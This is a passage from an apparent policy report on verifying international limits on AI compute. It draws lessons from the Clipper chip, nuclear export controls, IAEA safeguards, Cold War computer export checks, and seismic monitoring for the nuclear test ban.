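The US government tried the secret approach in the 1990s with a device meant to reconcile privacy and surveillance. In 1992 AT&T announced a unit that encrypted ordinary telephone calls, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to Blaze, the NSA "hurriedly" drew up an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy a large number. *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994), from the US standards agency NIST, described the underlying idea as about five years old. Both accounts can be true if the NSA hurriedly designed a product around an older idea.

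The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993, encrypted calls strongly but let the government decrypt them. With each call it sent an access field containing a locked copy of that call's key. Two government agencies each held half of what was needed to unlock it, and would hand over their halves for a lawful wiretap. The receiving chip refused to decrypt a call without an apparently valid access field.

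NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) left out the encryption algorithm, Skipjack, and the method for making the access field because both were secret. The standard depended on this secrecy because, as NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) explains, anyone who knew the algorithm could build a device with the strong encryption but without the government's way in.

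NIST received comments on the proposal from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals were hostile, and 15 of the industry organisations and 193 of the individuals complained about the secret algorithm. A campaign group had collected and forwarded most of the individual comments, so they weren't all independent. But one member of NIST's advisory board called the proposal "content-free", and several respondents warned that other countries wouldn't accept a technology they couldn't examine.

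The government responded by showing the algorithm to a few respected outside experts, as the White House (1993) had promised. A chronology by the privacy group EPIC dates their interim report to 28 July 1993, and NIST summarised their findings the following February. The experts saw no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking the cipher, and expected the cost of breaking it to take 36 years to fall to what breaking the older standard cost at the time. These conclusions were about the cipher, but the problem turned out to be in the access field.

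Blaze worked at AT&T's own research laboratory. After a meeting there, the NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him sample cards containing a later version of the Clipper chip, and agreed that he could publish what he found. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a user could use the strong encryption and communicate with ordinary Clipper devices while sending an access field that passed the chip's test but was useless to the government. Blaze hadn't opened the chip or learned any of its secrets. The method took about 42 minutes on his prototype, which was too long for a phone call but bearable for email or stored files.

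Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with noticing the weak point first. Shirriff raised it on a public internet forum on 27 January 1994, less than two weeks before NIST published its approval of the standard. Even the small part of the design that was public was enough for an outsider to see where it might fail.

The official reply, NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, pointed out that users' privacy was unaffected, as Blaze himself had said. It added that the designers had known a determined user could defeat the access feature, and had accepted this. If so, secrecy had kept everyone else from judging whether the compromise was good. The compromise was also difficult to reverse. Blaze thought a sturdier access field would probably require reworking many parts of the system, from the chips to the software that used them.

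Only AT&T ever made a full product with the chip, priced at over $1,000. The government eventually abandoned the programme, and the NSA published Skipjack in 1998. Blaze thinks the paper may have hastened the end but that Clipper would have failed anyway. The store of keys was a tempting target for spies, and software was making encryption almost free just as Clipper required special hardware. Clipper was also unlikely to catch careful criminals. NIST itself said that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would probably choose something simpler, such as a different device.

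Clipper is weak evidence that secrecy by itself ruins a programme, since using it was voluntary, whereas a treaty could require owners to fit the devices. It is better evidence about how flaws are found. Someone with physical access to the device found a flaw in a part that the official reviewers' published findings didn't cover, and every prover under a treaty would have the same access.

### What openness costs

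Publishing a design lets each state question every choice in it. Aarne and Petrie expect that the most suspicious states may reject any existing design and insist on a new one. They would limit the delay by treating the security chip and the enclosure differently. Open security chips such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already exist, and reviewers can check much of their logic mathematically. The enclosure is more likely to need a joint design from the beginning. Secrecy also causes delays. A Clipper manufacturer needed secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and in June 1994 NIST expected a second manufacturer to start production only by early 1996.

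Chip companies have a more direct objection, since publishing their valuable designs would give them to competitors. The interlock was partly a response to this. If a separate chip, the guarantee processor, does the checking, its makers can publish everything about it while Nvidia keeps its own designs private. The 2024 flexHEG report adds that a separate chip is easier to audit and to reuse with other companies' accelerators. However, a thief or a dishonest supplier could take accelerators before the guarantee processor is installed. Pairing each accelerator with one particular guarantee processor would stop it from running alone, but this needs the manufacturer's help. An accelerator with a private design might also contain a hidden function. Its messages would have to get past the interlock, though they might be disguised as ordinary output.

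The strongest case for secrecy is in physical security. A box with sensors in its walls may become less secure when everyone knows how it works, whereas a good cipher does not. Petrie and Aarne say that attackers have more of an advantage in hardware than in cryptography, and that makers of secure hardware commonly rely on keeping their methods secret. Publishing the exact position of each sensor would save an attacker some work. But a state that owns thousands of the devices can destroy a few dozen to find the sensors, so secrecy would probably delay it by months rather than stop it permanently. Secrecy may help more against smugglers, who have fewer devices and worse laboratories.

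Some checks depend on the prover not knowing how they work. Software that guesses from a chip's activity whether the chip is training a model is easier to fool if the owner can test disguises against it beforehand. Petrie and Aarne suggest updating that software regularly and running each new version on old records, so that an owner who fools one version could still be caught by a later one. Random checks also leave a cheat unsure of escaping detection, and the verifier can publish its sampling method as long as nobody knows in advance which records it will pick.

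Attackers can also study a published standard for as long as it stays unchanged, and one flaw may affect every device in the world. Signed updates can repair the software and change the rules, but a physical flaw, such as an enclosure wall that is too thin, would require inspections, extra seals or new hardware. But a secret design also stays unchanged once it is in a chip. NIST told the Senate that changing the keys in a Clipper chip after manufacture meant replacing the hardware.

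### What public review can do in a few weeks

FlexHEG could be years away on its designers' timetable. If an emergency came first, governments would have to use what they had. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a quick, "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology, and to replace it later. Petrie and colleagues imagine combining commercial confidential computing, which academics have repeatedly shown to have physical weaknesses, with a custom network card that guards a whole server. Locks, seals and cameras would protect the machines. Experts from each side would read the plans and the code, question any choice that looked odd, and take sample parts apart.

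Despite such haste, the owner could still be largely protected against spying if the device is simple. If a box has only one outgoing cable, its owner can record what it sends, hold back anything unexpected, or keep the building off the internet without understanding every circuit. Building the software from published code could also be quick if the makers had prepared the code for publication. These safeguards limit what a bad device can do, so they are useful even if reviewers miss a flaw.

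Confidence that the check can't be beaten is much harder to get in a few weeks. The Clipper experts published an interim report about 15 weeks after the announcement. Shirriff's remark came after nine months, but outsiders had so little to work with that the delay is weak evidence of how fast a full public review would go. Blaze describes his experiments as simple, so giving samples to many skilled people on the first day might reveal the obvious flaws quickly, though subtle ones would probably take longer.

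A team designing verification hardware in an emergency can rely on some earlier review if it uses parts that outsiders have already attacked, such as AES and a well-tested open security chip. But the connections between the parts would be new. The Clipper chip's cipher passed its review, but the design around it failed, so reviewers with only a few weeks would do well to start with the connections.

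Petrie and colleagues hope that AI systems will write much of the checking software, and that other AIs will use at least as much computing power to look for mistakes in it. That could make reviewing code and circuit logic much faster. It would help less with the enclosure, which people have to build, heat, drill and X-ray before they know whether it works. An improvised system would probably lack a trustworthy enclosure and have to depend on guards and inspectors from both sides.

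## Technology controls made after a shock

Governments have several times rewritten their controls on a dangerous technology soon after an event showed the old ones had failed. Three of these episodes are well documented: India's nuclear test in 1974, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, and the exposure in 1987 of illegal machine-tool sales to the Soviet Union. The controls on trade with the Soviet bloc also included checks on how buyers used Western computers, which are probably the closest precedent for verifying AI compute.

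### India's test and the suppliers' group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold to India, and the United States had supplied heavy water for the Indian programme. The test surprised the US government, partly because its intelligence agencies hadn't been looking for signs of one, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*.

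The existing rules had a known gap. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let exporters sell nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, kept a "trigger list" of goods that needed safeguards. But the treaty didn't cover technology as such, so the list left out the technology for enriching uranium and for separating plutonium from used fuel, either of which can produce material for a bomb. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and didn't belong to the committee.

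US officials proposed talks with other suppliers about these technologies eight weeks before the test, in a report dated 25 March 1974 that is included in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The test made the proposal urgent. Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, endorsed such talks on 3 June and decided in August to go ahead with a suppliers' group.

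Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large, public conference and a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states, and he chose the quiet meeting. It took months to persuade France, whose diplomats feared other countries would see the group as a cartel. West Germany would join only if France did. Kissinger therefore promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, met in London in April 1975. By November, 18 months after the test, they had agreed on the guidelines of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

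The guidelines required buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives and to accept safeguards on everything on the trigger list, which now included enrichment and reprocessing technology. Suppliers were to show restraint in selling such technology and consult one another about sensitive cases. Each government applied the guidelines, which weren't a treaty, through its own export policy.

The need for consensus weakened the controls. Canada wanted buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards ("full-scope safeguards"), including those they had built themselves. France refused, and the United States didn't insist because it feared losing France. The trigger list also left out dual-use goods, ordinary industrial products that could serve a weapons programme. Officials knew about this gap at the time. In 1978 and 1979 the British discovered that the network run by A. Q. Khan,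 who was helping Pakistan to build a bomb, was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that enrichment centrifuges need.

Haste explains only some of this. France objected to full-scope safeguards on principle and was still objecting in 1977, so another year of talks probably wouldn't have changed its mind. But US officials wanted to bring France in quickly because West Germany was selling nuclear technology to Brazil under safeguards they thought too loose. Their hurry made it harder to hold out for better terms.

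The group doubled to 14 members in 1976 and stopped meeting in 1978, when its members couldn't agree on what to do next. By then it had let the IAEA publish the guidelines, partly to answer the complaint that it was a secret cartel. Governments kept using the guidelines, but the trigger list stayed the same until 1991. The members started meeting again only after the discoveries in Iraq. They then tightened their export controls and adopted the full-scope safeguards Canada had wanted in 1975.

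The group now has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. India, whose test led to the group's creation, is still not a member. The members have granted India an exception to the full-scope rule, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that they have rejected every application from India and Pakistan because neither has joined the NPT.

### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

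Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, but for 20 years IAEA inspectors had mostly checked the material that states declared, at declared sites. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the world learned that it had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while under these safeguards.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* records that some of Iraq's undeclared work took place at inspected sites, in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited. *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, from Australia's DFAT, explains that routine inspections covered only agreed "strategic points", so the inspectors had no right to enter the neighbouring buildings. Other major parts of the programme were far from any declared site, and routine inspections would probably never have found them. In the framework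 that Baker and colleagues propose for AI compute, Iraq defeated both parts of the second goal, with undeclared work at declared sites (2.A) and with undeclared sites (2.B).

The inspectors who uncovered the programme had much wider powers, which the UN Security Council had imposed on a defeated country. They used satellite images extensively. Environmental analysis, in which a laboratory tests dust or a cloth wiped over a surface for minute traces of nuclear material, later became another standard tool. Both techniques existed before 1991, but their use in ordinary safeguards was new, as was the aim of finding things that a state hadn't declared.

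In 1993 the IAEA's governing board asked for proposals to strengthen the system in time for a conference on the NPT two years later, so the work became known as Programme 93+2. According to the Acronym Institute, the board in March 1995 separated the measures that existing agreements allowed from those that needed new legal authority. For example, inspectors could take environmental samples in places they already had a right to visit, but needed new authority to enter other buildings on the site.

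Those further rights took longer to obtain. The IAEA secretariat put a draft protocol before the board in June 1996, and the board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, six years after the discoveries. States that adopt it must tell the IAEA more about their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access. When a state has both the protocol and a full safeguards agreement in force, the IAEA can draw a conclusion about whether the state has undeclared material, as well as whether its declared material is still where it should be.

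But each state decides whether to accept the protocol. By March 2023, nearly 26 years after the board approved it, the protocol was in force in 141 states, and another 13 had signed it but not brought it into force, according to the IAEA.

The IAEA acted slowly, so haste did little harm here. The delay came from the original agreements, which gave inspectors too little access and required each state's consent to any change. An agreement on AI compute that let inspectors see only declared racks would have the same weakness, even with better sensors on those racks.

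### Computers sold to the Soviet bloc

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from communist countries. CoCom kept long lists of restricted items. A member that wanted to sell one had to ask for an exception, and any other member could object. *Swimming with the coelacanth (2024)*, a history of Britain's part in the system, describes how the United States used its objections to hold up British computer sales in 1970, until the prime minister appealed personally to President Nixon.

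Computers were difficult to control because the same machine could run a factory or help design a warhead. In March 1974 Nixon decided that sales of medium-sized computers could go through a simplified procedure if the buyer accepted certain checks. The decision, reproduced in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), raised the speed limit for this procedure from 8 to 32 million bits a second. The buyer had to sign a promise of peaceful use and give the seller access to the computer. The seller had to visit every month, or every quarter for slower machines, and report on what the computer was doing. These conditions came from an ordinary policy review, not a scandal, at a time when the United States wanted more trade with the Soviet Union.

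Faster machines needed individual approval, and in 1975 the US government licensed a large computer for the Kama River truck plant in the Soviet Union. Officials planned to have the seller's employees on site for four or five years to record how the plant used the computer's time, according to *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The company refused, fearing that the Soviet authorities would charge its staff with espionage if they were caught with such records. Under a compromise, the plant's representative would send monthly reports to the US embassy and the company would countersign them. The auditors later tried to find out which safeguards were in the final licence, but the Commerce Department couldn't find the document.

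The most complete record concerns IBM's plan to computerise reservations at Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (Ellsworth, 1975) gave the Commerce Secretary the findings of a Pentagon-led task force. IBM proposed two linked computers, one partly as a backup, and the task force worried that Soviet staff could separate them and use one for military work.

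The task force first considered changing the hardware to limit floating-point arithmetic (the operations now counted in FLOP), which weapons design needs but hotel bookings don't. IBM could disable it for about $50,000. But every machine in the series came with a small disk containing the instructions for it, so Soviet engineers could have restored it with that disk and a slight change to the wiring. Slowing the arithmetic down would have required rewriting software, which would have cost about $3 million. The task force decided that no practical change to the processors would work, and instead proposed conditions on how Intourist ran the machines.

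| Condition proposed in 1975 | Purpose | Nearest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 24 disk drives at first, when IBM had planned 48 | To leave less spare capacity | A limit on the size of a cluster |
| A monthly report on each processor's time, including hours idle, under repair and switched off | To reveal time that nobody can explain | Compute accounting |
| IBM's own operating system, unmodified, to produce the figures | To make the records harder to fake | Attestation of software |
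| IBM staff on site for at least three years, with free access | To compare the reports with what people see | Resident inspectors |
| Loss of IBM's staff, support and spare parts after a breach | To make cheating costly | Licences that run out |

If more than a quarter of the computer's running time was poorly accounted for, US officials could ask for more information and closer monitoring. The task force thought these measures could be reasonably effective against large military diversions. It had no answer to the concern that the KGB would use the booking system to track travellers. Processing reservations was a legitimate use of the computer, and records of processing time would not show who else read the results.

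It also warned that safeguards "provide no guarantee" and become less reliable overall as the number of sites grows. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious undetected diversion, the risk may be acceptable with one site, but with 20 the chance of at least one such diversion is about 64 per cent.

Safeguards also depended on how much the seller's government wanted the sale. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) shows that China refused on-site checks, and in 1975 the United States turned down the sale of a powerful Burroughs computer. But France was pressing for approval of another American-designed machine, the Cyber 172, which China wanted for oil exploration. In October 1976 the United States accepted a single technician on site for 18 months, without unrestricted access to the computer. In a memorandum approving a sale to China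 that month, apparently the same one, the White House acknowledged that the terms fell short of the 1974 safeguards and said the approval set no precedent.

Checks of this kind continued after the Cold War. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, set out standard conditions that were still in use after 2006. They required buyers of fast computers in certain countries to keep usage logs for two years and let US officials examine their programs at short notice. The Next Platform interviewed an IBM engineer who had checked the logs of a Chinese weather-forecasting supercomputer and contributed to quarterly reports on its use.

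US exporters sold 390 such computers to countries of concern in the 1998 fiscal year, but officials completed checks on only 104 of them, all with favourable results. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that almost two-thirds of the other 286 had gone to China, which didn't allow such visits until June 1998 and then allowed them only for some sales. Completed visits mainly confirmed where the computer was, and GAO noted that inspectors could learn only a limited amount about how it was used. Inspectors of AI chips face the same difficulty.

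### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold computer-controlled machine tools to the Soviet Union, and the Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the computers and software for them. CoCom's rules already forbade the sale. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* reports that Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older, unrestricted models, and that Norway's trade ministry listed Kongsberg's part of the sale as spares for a civilian plant. The equipment helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter and harder to track.

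Nobody seems to have discovered the Toshiba-Kongsberg sales through routine checks. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case* gives conflicting accounts of how they became known. In one, an employee of a Japanese company tried to blackmail the others involved and eventually went to CoCom. Enforcement had failed, since the goods were on the control list and officials had accepted false descriptions of them.

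Governments responded quickly once the case became public in 1987. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1987), by 18 September Japan had raised its criminal penalties, extended the time limit for prosecutions and tightened its licensing, and Norway was about to introduce a comprehensive new law. The United States used its existing powers. A government paper released by the CIA (1987) mentions an audit of Toshiba's internal controls and a refusal to renew a Toshiba subsidiary's distribution licence.

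The shock also led CoCom's members to reduce the number of goods they had to police. A January 1988 press report, reposted as Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, describes an agreement to strengthen enforcement and remove some less advanced computers from the list.

Japan's reform left the most important decisions with the trade ministry, which had let the machines through and whose main job was to promote trade. The Christian Science Monitor reported in March 1988 that the ministry still controlled licensing. The new law provided for it to consult the foreign ministry on security matters, but a foreign ministry official said the trade ministry alone decided which cases to refer. Higher penalties were easier to pass in a few months than a transfer of power between ministries, though a slower reform might have met the same resistance.

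CoCom lasted only a few more years. The United States agreed to relax the rules in 1990, after years of pressure from allies, and the committee closed in 1994. In 1996 its former members and other countries, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which kept the practice of maintaining common lists of weapons and dual-use goods but dropped the veto. Members exchange information about certain sales, and each decides for itself what to license.

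### Do emergency rules last?

If emergency rules tend to persist, a verification system improvised in a few weeks could shape AI governance for decades. In an extreme case, Britain's main export-control law dated from 1939 and was not replaced until May 2004, though the official notes to the *Export Control Act 2002* describe it as a temporary wartime measure. Parliament amended it in 1990 so that it no longer depended on the emergency of 1939. The law may have lasted partly because officials kept finding new uses for it, including restricting exports of works of art, live horses and textile machinery.

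The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows how decision rules keep the original controls in place. The group works by consensus, so any member that prefers the current text can block a change. Countries outside the group may object more strongly, but they have no vote. India has objected for decades and obtained an exception for itself, but the group's members still make the rules.

Control lists last because somebody has to argue for removing each item, while technology keeps advancing. In the 1960s the British electronics industry complained that CoCom's lists would catch up with integrated circuits only when these were as common as lamps. It also suspected American companies of keeping items on the lists until they were ready to sell to Eastern Europe themselves. Yet British officials wanted to keep CoCom, because without it Britain's competitors might sell whatever they liked.

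Sunk costs (money already spent, which makes people reluctant to change course) had less visible effect in these cases because most of the controls were written rules, and a government can delete a line from a list for almost nothing. Hardware is more expensive to change. IBM's $3 million estimate for slowing down Intourist's computers covered only the software changes for one installation, and replacing a mechanism in millions of AI chips would cost far more. The history of written controls may therefore understate how long an improvised device would stay in use.

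There is also good evidence that emergency rules can change. During the Korean War, CoCom imposed stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Its members dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and introduced new ones covering 42 items in 1969. By March 1975 they had lifted these for every item except computers. Gong attributes the change to allies that competed for Chinese orders but still needed one another's consent to sell. The need for agreement didn't stop reform in this case, because nearly every member stood to gain from it.

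Limits on computer speed changed because they soon looked outdated. A US review found that widely available computers had exceeded the 1995 control levels, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expected companies to be selling single chips above the old threshold for a "high performance computer" by early 2000. Congress had written some of the computer controls into law, which made them harder to adjust. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* describes later pressure to repeal them.

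The parts of a control that go out of date quickly, such as speed limits and lists of goods, seem easier to revise than its legal powers, membership and voting rules. If the same holds for AI compute, governments could more safely improvise a FLOP threshold than rules on who holds a veto or which buildings inspectors may enter. The Additional Protocol shows how slowly states grant new rights of access, even after an undisputed failure.

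Three cases can't establish this, especially when they are well known because the shock led to new rules. Galeev and Sastry mention two other serious diversions to the Soviet Union, a semiconductor smuggling operation in 1977–80 and a shipment of VAX computers in 1983, neither of which brought a strong American response. A study of every such shock, including the forgotten ones, might find that most changed little. The cases also aren't independent, since the discoveries in Iraq also revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

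These three responses are also imperfect models for AI. Export controls mostly restrict a government's own companies, whereas a treaty on compute would have rival states inspecting each other. Because all three responses followed a shock, they also can't show how a system designed well in advance would have performed. Nuclear test monitoring is a better example of advance design, since scientists began work on it decades before the treaty it was meant to serve.

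## Nuclear test verification, designed decades before the treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, and a worldwide network of instruments checks for them. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War first designed such a network in 1958, 38 years before the treaty.

Underground tests were the hardest to verify. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive dust that aircraft can collect, but a distant verifier can detect a deeply buried one only by its seismic waves, which travel through the Earth like those of an earthquake. The verifier then has to work out whether an explosion or an earthquake caused them.

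### The experts' network of 1958

The Soviet Union wanted to ban tests first and work out the controls later, while the United States wanted the controls first. President Eisenhower suggested that scientists meet before the diplomats did, and called their studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets took this to mean a treaty was certain and the scientists only had to settle the details. The Americans meant that the scientists would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

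The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Its members had seismic data from only one fully contained underground explosion, a US test called Rainier with a yield equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. They also had only one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground first moves down.

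The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismographs, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of unidentified events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts didn't agree on who would order a visit. The West wanted a visit after every suspicious event, and the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

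The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the experts' report. Talks began on 31 October.

### New data, and two readings of it

The United States carried out another series of underground tests, Hardtack II, that October. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* shows officials discussing the results in late December. The strongest signals were only about 60 per cent as large as the experts had expected based on the Rainier test, and the first movement of the ground was harder to read. US seismologists concluded that the experts' findings for five-kiloton explosions were closer to the truth for 20-kiloton ones. Stations could still detect most explosions, but they would have more trouble telling them from earthquakes.

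The officials agreed to tell the Soviet delegation before telling the press, to show good faith. The Soviets still refused for months to consider the data, arguing that the Americans had used a different seismograph from the one specified at Geneva.

Physicists at RAND then described a way to cheat. A bomb set off inside a large enough underground cavity would press on the walls without crushing them, which might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A US government panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten more likely. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to break it.

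American and Soviet scientists, with a small British team, reviewed the evidence in Geneva in late 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that every scientist's position matched his country's. The Soviets left out readings from stations at distances where seismic waves are weak, and the Americans kept them. For a one-kiloton explosion, the US formula gave a seismic magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gave 4.2. The Americans therefore estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. A formula published in 1981 for the Nevada test site gives a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the US and Soviet magnitudes.

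This doesn't prove that either side argued in bad faith, since there were so few explosions to study that both interpretations were defensible. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a test ban, helped present the cavity theory even though it damaged the case for a ban.

Some of the American estimates were far too pessimistic. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes, underestimated what a good network could detect, and used a formula that overstated the size of the explosion corresponding to each magnitude.

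That last error also affected the negotiations. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests that produced a magnitude of 4.75 or more. The table shows the yield *Y*, in kilotons, that this limit would have allowed under formulas from Richards and Zavales.

| Formula | Relation between magnitude *m* and yield | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| US estimate, about 1960 | *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y* | 19 kilotons |
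| Nevada test site, published in 1981 | *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | About 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, published in 1992 | *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 2.5 kilotons |

The same magnitude limit would have been about four times as strict for the Soviet Union as for the United States, because the rock at the Soviet site transmits seismic waves more efficiently. Neither government knew this in 1960. The Soviet Union, which hadn't yet carried out an underground nuclear test, accepted the limit but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests.

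### What Vela paid for

Berkner's panel recommended a large research programme, and the US Defense Department started one, called Vela, on 2 September 1959. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists Vela's aims as detecting smaller explosions, telling them from earthquakes and developing methods of on-site inspection. Before 1960, US seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. By 1970, Vela had spent $202 million on seismology.

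Much of the money went to equipment. Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States, and for large arrays of linked instruments. It also developed satellites that carried sensors for the flashes and radiation of nuclear explosions, as DARPA's *Vela* describes. The first pair went into orbit in October 1963.

By 1962 the research was making a test ban look easier to verify. Instruments at the bottom of deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly. Better earthquake records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. But when the United States conducted a test in a salt formation in December 1961, seismologists placed the explosion about 130 kilometres underground when it was really at about 350 metres, and also got its position wrong. Under inspection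 rules the Soviets had proposed, it would have passed as an earthquake.

Seismologists made the most useful discovery in the early 1960s, too late for the negotiators. They found that earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions do. In June 1963, one team published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Among events with similar short-period waves, most earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from an explosion. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a test ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963.

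Nobody built the 170-post network proposed at Geneva. Richards and Zavales estimate that it could have monitored events about ten times smaller than the United States then required. But they had three decades of data that were not available to senators in 1963, who had only the conflicting estimates of the time.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The governments also disagreed over how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory, because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. In 1961 the United States asked for 20 a year and the Soviet Union offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 both sides were keener to reach a deal, and President Kennedy lowered the US request to eight to ten, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept only two or three.

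The number of inspections could have mattered. US officials expected about 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above. If there were 12 and one was a secret test, inspectors would have a 25 per cent chance of choosing the right site with three random inspections and a 75 per cent chance with nine. They would then still have to find evidence of a test deep underground.

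Three American and three Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic seismographs, known as black boxes, inside each country. The Soviet government offered to let foreign staff help install them. The United States thought that as few as seven boxes might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three, and the West still wanted inspections. The black boxes are the closest parallel in these talks to the devices that engineers now want to put in a rival's data centres.

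Better instruments might not have saved the comprehensive ban. Kennedy's government doubted that enough senators would vote for a ban even if the Soviets agreed on a number. Richards and Zavales also point out that scientists can estimate what a network will detect, but whether that is good enough is a political judgement. Throughout these years, officials kept asking technical panels to make that judgement for them.

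In December 1958, US officials considered banning only atmospheric tests, with "the simple inspection system this would require". The United States and Britain proposed a draft partial ban in August 1962. When negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, they gave up on a comprehensive ban within days and finished a treaty almost identical to that draft on 25 July. The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It doesn't mention verification, because each country could watch for such tests with its own instruments.

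The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow weapons development. To win the support of the US military chiefs, Kennedy promised an extensive underground test programme and better monitoring. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Twenty years of rehearsals

Those tests gave seismologists plenty of explosions to study. In the late 1960s Norway and the United States agreed to build NORSAR, a large seismic array in Norway. According to a book review published by the Oslo institute PRIO, a post-Cold War comparison with US and Soviet records showed that NORSAR had registered all of their tests.

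But a treaty would need a monitoring system that many countries ran together. After a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce one. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts how they won support for a permanent group with a clear mandate. On 22 July 1976, the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), although nobody was then negotiating a comprehensive ban. Its task was to specify a global network of stations, the communications between them, and centres to process the data.

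The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Level II was the much larger full recording, which countries would send only on request. In the early trials, staff measured paper records by eye and sent the results by telex over the network that weather services used.

| Trial | Dates | Stations | Data centres | What countries exchanged |
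|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | Measurements |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 in 34 countries | The same three and Canberra | Measurements and full recordings |
| Third | January 1995 to February 2000 | A planned 58 primary and 93 auxiliary | Arlington, near Washington | Continuous recordings from the primary stations |

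The first trial tested communications more than seismology. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) explains that the spread of stations depended entirely on which countries volunteered and which stations they offered. Large areas had little coverage, but the trial still tested procedures as intended.

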